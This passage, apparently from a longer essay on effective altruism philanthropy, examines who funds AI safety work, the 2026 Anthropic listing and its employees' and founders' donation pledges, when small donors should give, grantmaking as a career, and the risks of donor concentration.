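In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in federal departments and Congress. Critics argued that this gave one group of donors too much influence. They thought it drew attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes, and could lead to licensing rules that would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

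Horizon replies that it is non-partisan and takes no policy positions. It says that funders don't choose or place its fellows, and that the offices select the fellows and direct their work. TechCongress also describes itself as non-partisan, and its fellows can work for members of either party.

An office that can choose and dismiss its fellows has real protection against a donor who tries to dictate policy. But donors can still affect which subjects get expert attention, as they can with Tarbell's reporters. If nobody pays for experts on discrimination, a busy office may hear more about catastrophes. Companies can similarly gain attention because they can afford lobbyists who offer free advice all year. Congress could depend less on donors and companies by paying for more technical staff of its own. Until then, a fellow can tell colleagues who funds the post and point them to good experts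 who disagree.

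## Donors and grantmakers: the record of giving

Research fellowships, reporters covering AI and congressional fellows all depend on donors, and for most of its history the field had very few large ones. The table lists the best known. The total for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna comes from an Associated Press article on KSL, a Utah news site. The other figures come from donors' and recipients' own publications.

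| Donor | Gift | When |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel, technology investor | More than $1 million to the Singularity Institute | From 2006 |
| Elon Musk | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants | 2015 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Coefficient Giving | Over $8 billion to all causes | Since 2014 |
| Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper to the Future of Life Institute | 2021 |
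| Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype | $51 million in grants | 2024 alone |

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these, but most of its money has gone to other causes. In a 2023 overview of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese estimated that it had spent about $336 million of $2.8 billion, or 12%, on AI safety. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly recommends health charities, to $1 billion. The total of over $8 billion is uncertain, because a comparison Transformer made earlier in 2026 implied about $4 billion. The two figures may count different things, such as promised grants or money from other donors.

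Todd estimated that the effective altruism movement spent about $416 million in 2019. Global health received 44% of it, farm animal welfare 13%, and AI risk and biosecurity about 10% each. An estimated 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. If each costs $160,000 a year, as in the earlier break-even example, the field spends about $176 million a year. Part of that comes from AI companies and governments.

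Tallinn kept a promise he made in 2020 to fund grants worth at least 20,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, each year through 2024. He valued the ether at each year's lowest price, so his target for 2024 was about $42 million, which he exceeded by $9 million.

Some of these donors also own shares in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally.

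### Smaller donors and their pledges

Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2009, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income for life. It began with 23 members and now has about 12,000, who have given more than $500 million, according to the Turkish newspaper Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı*. That averages about $42,000 each, but many members joined recently and a few rich ones raise the average. Ord promised to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year, which he expected to total about £1 million over his career.

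Pledge membership doesn't show how many people earn to give, since a nurse who gives 10% counts the same as a trader who gives half. The 22 people in 80,000 Hours' 2016 survey gave an average of about $500,000 a year each, so a few successful earners can give more than hundreds of ordinary pledgers combined.

It is also hard to tell how many people keep their pledges. In its evaluation of 2020 to 2022, Giving What We Can found that fewer members recorded donations over time, but those who did gave more, which kept the average from falling. Some of the others may have stopped giving, and some may have only stopped reporting it.

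Even a modest dropout rate greatly reduces how much donors give over a career. If 5% of donors stopped each year (an invented rate), 60% would still be giving after ten years and 21% after thirty. A thirty-year pledge would then be worth about 16 years of donations on average. Sophie's advantage in MacAskill's example would shrink by almost half, although charity workers leave their jobs too.

Jeff Kaufman, whose history of earning to give appeared earlier, is a well-documented case. He worked as a programmer at Google for most of a decade, and he and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away up to half their income. Wise started out as a social worker and later joined the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022, when the movement had far more money than before, Kaufman took a large pay cut to work on detecting new pathogens in sewage. FTX collapsed a few months later. He now directs this work at SecureBio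 and still donates. His skills were useful in direct work, which isn't true of every high earner, but his case shows that a donor can change routes after ten years.

Dario Amodei, another early pledger, was a student when he became Giving What We Can's 43rd member in 2010. He is now Anthropic's chief executive. Very few donors have careers like his, but he and his colleagues may soon give away much more than everyone else in the field combined.

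### The Anthropic money

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company priced them at $83, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and the offering was worth $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The company itself sold nearly 98% of the shares, so very little of the money went to people who might donate it.

The charitable money comes from four promises, and the sums differ a great deal in how firm they are.

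| Promise | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million shares, or $71 billion at the same price | Anthropic owns the fund and decides what it pays for |
| Employees' pledges | Perhaps $23 billion | Depends on each employee following through |
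| Company match for those pledges | Over 550 million shares, or about $46 billion | Anthropic has reserved the shares, but owes them only if employees give |

UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch valued the last three promises at about $156 billion. TechCrunch used a price of roughly $95 a share. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the price had dropped below $83 by the Tuesday after the listing. A $10 fall in the share price cuts the value of the founders' pledge alone by more than $13 billion.

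**The founders' pledge.** The pledges are not legally binding, according to Takvim's account of the company's listing documents. Founders often hold on to their shares to keep control of their company, but Anthropic's founders have less reason to. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for the listing, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. That share has no financial value, and they would keep its votes even if they gave away all their ordinary shares. They don't have complete control, because a separate trust elects most of the board.

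Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value, and the next threshold is $124.50 a share. The fund is a limited liability company, so it doesn't have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, as American charitable foundations generally do, and could hold its shares for decades. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

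Anthropic matches each share that early employees donate with three more. People with offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later get a one-to-one match, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Someone joining now who gives $100,000 in shares could direct $200,000 to charity, while an early employee giving the same amount could direct $400,000. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged shares probably belong to early employees.

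Some of this money has already left the company. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August, and settled the match in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. Depending on the mix of match rates, the employees' own gifts were worth between $0.7 billion and $2 billion, so the total including the match was $2.7 billion to $4 billion.

Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. The donor gets the tax benefit at once and can wait years before recommending a grant. So laboratories and policy institutes may so far have received very little of the $2.7 to $4 billion transferred to charity.

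Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the AP article. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must use trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

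The prospectus staggers when shareholders as a group can sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 316 million shares can be sold on the first day and up to about 1.6 billion within 76 days, mostly by employees and other holders who aren't founders. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than 180 days after the prospectus, or about mid-May 2027. These figures are limits on what people may sell and don't show what they will donate.

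A nonprofit foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, so that stake doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise to donate shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values it at about $130 billion, which implies a company valuation of $500 billion. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

### How much may go to risk reduction

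TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism. The movement also funds global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are trying to attract the new donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, expects quite a bit of new support for animals. He has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, but thinks his contacts with the advisers who plan donors' giving may matter more.

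The Public Benefit Fund looks less promising for long-term risk work. Anthropic says its AI safety research will stay inside the company, and its main example of a use for the fund is helping workers harmed by AI. The company has already committed $200 million to studying that problem. It also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, though not from the fund. One founder plans to donate to a US government savings programme for children, according to the Treasury secretary.

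The employees' pledges and the match are therefore the best basis for an estimate. TechCrunch puts their total at $76 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes, so the estimate here uses only half the money, spread evenly over ten years, which is $3.8 billion a year. The table compares the part that might go to long-term risk work with the $176 million a year now spent on AI safety.

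| Share going to long-term risk work | Extra money a year | Spending compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, like Coefficient Giving's AI safety share up to 2023 | $456 million | 3.6 times |
| 25% | $950 million | 6.4 times |
| 50% | $1.9 billion | 11.8 times |

All three rows are guesses, and a lower share price would reduce every figure. Some of the money would go to biosecurity and other risks. But people who work at an AI company probably care more about AI than the average donor, so 12% may be too low, and even that share would more than triple spending.

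### What happens to a small donation

Because donors usually fund the best projects first, an extra dollar does less good as a field's budget grows. A common way to model this is to assume that the total good done grows with the logarithm of spending:

total good = k × ln(S)

where S is yearly spending and k is a constant. The good done by one extra dollar is then k/S. If spending triples, an extra dollar does a third as much good, so a donor who gives $8,000 achieves what $2,700 would have achieved before. In the break-even rule, this lowers the value of the marginal post and makes direct work relatively more attractive.

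Nobody has shown that spending on long-term risk follows this curve. Returns could fall more slowly. If an extra dollar's value is proportional to 1/√S, that dollar is worth 58% as much after the budget triples. Returns could also fall faster, because the field lacks experienced managers. An organisation that can't supervise more staff may leave an extra million dollars unspent. But the new money could attract managers and founders, who would create more projects worth funding.

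In December 2025 Kaufman argued that if charities are about to receive far more because of the expected Anthropic money, a small donor's dollars are worth more before that money arrives than afterwards. He said he would probably plan his own giving accordingly.

Suppose a donor can give now or invest for a year at a return of r. There is a probability p that spending will have tripled by then. Giving now is better if

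(1 + r) × (1 − 2p/3) < 1

A donor earning a 7% return should give now if she thinks the chance of tripling is above about 10%. But if a year's search would lead her to a project twice as good, she should give now only if the chance of tripling is above 80%. Donors who already know a good project therefore have the strongest reason to give now.

Kaufman's argument works only if the charity uses the money early. A charity with large reserves may save the donation and spend it after the Anthropic money arrives, when it will do less good. Other people can act on the same forecast. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in July 2026 that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster. If large donors all spend early, money will be less scarce now and the advantage of giving early will shrink. A small donor can therefore ask a charity what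 it would do in the next six months with an extra $8,000, and whether it could do that without the donation.

The new money might not arrive, because AI shares could crash or employees might keep theirs. Kaufman points out that charities would be safer than they were with FTX, because a fall in the share price wouldn't force them to return gifts that employees had made from honestly earned shares. A crash would make small donations more valuable again, so donors who gave everything early would regret it. Keeping back part of a year's giving is a reasonable hedge, especially for people who think a crash is likely.

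### What large donors leave unfunded

Providing $1 billion a year would take 125,000 people giving $8,000 each, about ten times as many people as belong to Giving What We Can. Small donors can't match the amounts larger funders give, so they have to find work that those funders overlook or can't support.

Individual donors may have an advantage over professional grantmakers in funding new projects. A careful investigation takes a professional grantmaker many hours whether the grant is $5,000 or $5 million, so small requests often aren't worth the time. A former colleague or teacher may already know that the applicant is capable, and can pay for two months of work to find out whether the idea is good. A donor who doesn't know the field or the people in it would probably do better to give through a fund.

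Small donors can also help groups stay independent. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 says that outside bodies reviewing its safety claims should have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy and is married to Anthropic's president, has noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the same kinds of nonprofits. A reviewer that relies on Anthropic staff for most of its budget has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even though receiving gifts is not the same as owning shares. Replacing that money would be hard but possible. At $160,000 a post, an organisation with 20 staff needs $3.2 million a year, or 400 donors giving $8,000 each.

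Other groups may get little Anthropic money because they oppose what the company does. Transformer lists PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A funder might also turn down a protest group because it thinks protests don't work, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Before funding a group because it lacks rich supporters, a donor should believe that its plan would reduce risk.

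Election campaigns also need many separate donors, because the law caps what each person can give a candidate.

People with little time to look for such opportunities can enter a donor lottery. In one version, 125 people each put $8,000 into a $1 million pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where it all goes. Each person still directs $8,000 on average, but only the winner needs to do research, and has good reason to spend weeks on it. The lottery suits people who trust their own judgement and can accept that they will probably have no say in where the money goes.

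### Grantmaking as a job

Grantmakers decide which projects receive other people's money. They read applications, interview applicants, call references, ask specialists about the plan, and recommend an amount. Later they check what happened and decide whether to renew the grant. Much of the work is turning down applicants, often people they know.

Grantmakers can also look for gaps and persuade someone to fill them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, which soon became an important source of AI policy research. Open Philanthropy's most controversial grant was $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, which may have given him some influence over safety, but the money also helped an organisation that went on to speed up the race to build powerful AI. People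 in the field still disagree about whether the grant was a mistake, so grantmakers can't expect clear feedback even on their largest decisions.

80,000 Hours considers grantmaking a key bottleneck, and the new money is a reason to agree. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, says that spending charitable money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically. The field would need 95 more grantmakers if long-term risk work received an extra $950 million a year, as in the middle row of the earlier table, and one person could carefully assess $10 million of grants a year (an invented figure).

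This evidence has weaknesses. Garg and Berger both run organisations that advise donors, and Berger's is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. A shortage of grantmakers also does not mean that employers will take most applicants, as Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment showed. Funders hesitate to give newcomers control of millions of dollars, and experienced staff need time to teach them how to use the money.

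A good grantmaker can have a very large effect, though. Someone who directs $20 million a year and chooses grants that are 5% better than the next candidate would choose adds as much each year as a $1 million donation, or 125 donations of $8,000. If the employer hires the wrong person, the loss is just as large. A 5% difference is too small to measure when the results are this uncertain, so neither the grantmaker nor the employer may ever find out whether the better candidate got the job.

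The job suits people who can judge plans and people on incomplete evidence, know at least one area well enough to notice weak work, and explain their reasons clearly in writing. They also need to seek out people outside their own circle and disclose conflicts of interest. Experience in research, government or running an organisation helps because it shows how projects usually fail. Quick, accurate judgement matters more than original ideas, so the job may suit someone who enjoys criticising plans more than carrying out their own.

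People can test their fit for grantmaking on a small scale by writing short assessments of five public grant proposals, predicting what each project will have done in a year, and asking a grantmaker to comment on the reasoning. Someone with savings can make a few small grants. Some programmes, such as the funding platform Manifund's, give individuals a budget to distribute.

### Whether a few donors steer the field

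Dagens PS notes in its report on the listing that a few rich people have an outsized influence on society when they choose which problems deserve money. In long-term risk work, they can also affect which ideas survive. Even without being told to, researchers who want a grant have a reason to choose subjects the funder likes and to keep quiet about the funder's mistakes.

Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees raise the conflict of interest discussed earlier, because these donors have a stake in what the research finds. If they fund most of the research on their own company's products, criticism of those products could decline even if no one suppresses it.

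A common reply is that much of the work wouldn't exist without these donors. Governments and universities paid little attention to AI risk before Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna funded it. The reply was good in 2015, but it is weaker now that several governments fund AI safety and a grant can draw people away from publicly funded work.

Others expect the new money to spread power among more donors. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in donation matching, so thousands of new donors could reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving. Berger says he doesn't expect his organisation to be overwhelmingly dominant. Shorb thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely on one funder, and expects medium-sized donors to matter a great deal.

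How much this helps depends on who decides where the money goes. If a thousand employees follow the same few advisers, their donations reflect only a few independent opinions. Coefficient Giving now runs funds that other people can join if they give over $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. These advisers help busy donors avoid naive choices, but they belong to much the same community, so a project that one of them dislikes may struggle to get funding through the others.

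Donors can design their grantmaking to make use of disagreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, asks several evaluators to estimate how much good each applicant would do with its first dollars and with further ones. Its rules tend to favor a project that excites one evaluator over one that they all mildly like. This allows unusual ideas to get funded, although someone still has to choose the evaluators.

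Relying on a few large donors also carries political risk for the people who accept their money. Officials in the Trump White House have attacked effective altruism, and Taylor Budowich, who used to work there, publicised a 2010 blog post by Amodei. In it, Amodei explained his 2009 donation and judged an adult's death to be two or three times worse than an infant's. A policy group that takes money from Anthropic's founders may have to answer for views like this in meetings on other subjects, as Flynn and Bores did for their donors during their campaigns.

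Public funding would reduce this dependence, but governments have their own interests and can cancel programmes after an election. An organisation is safest with several funders who disagree with one another and enough savings to survive losing any one of them. Few small nonprofits can manage that today. Donations from Anthropic employees could make it easier if the employees decide for themselves where to give, and harder if most of them follow the same advice.
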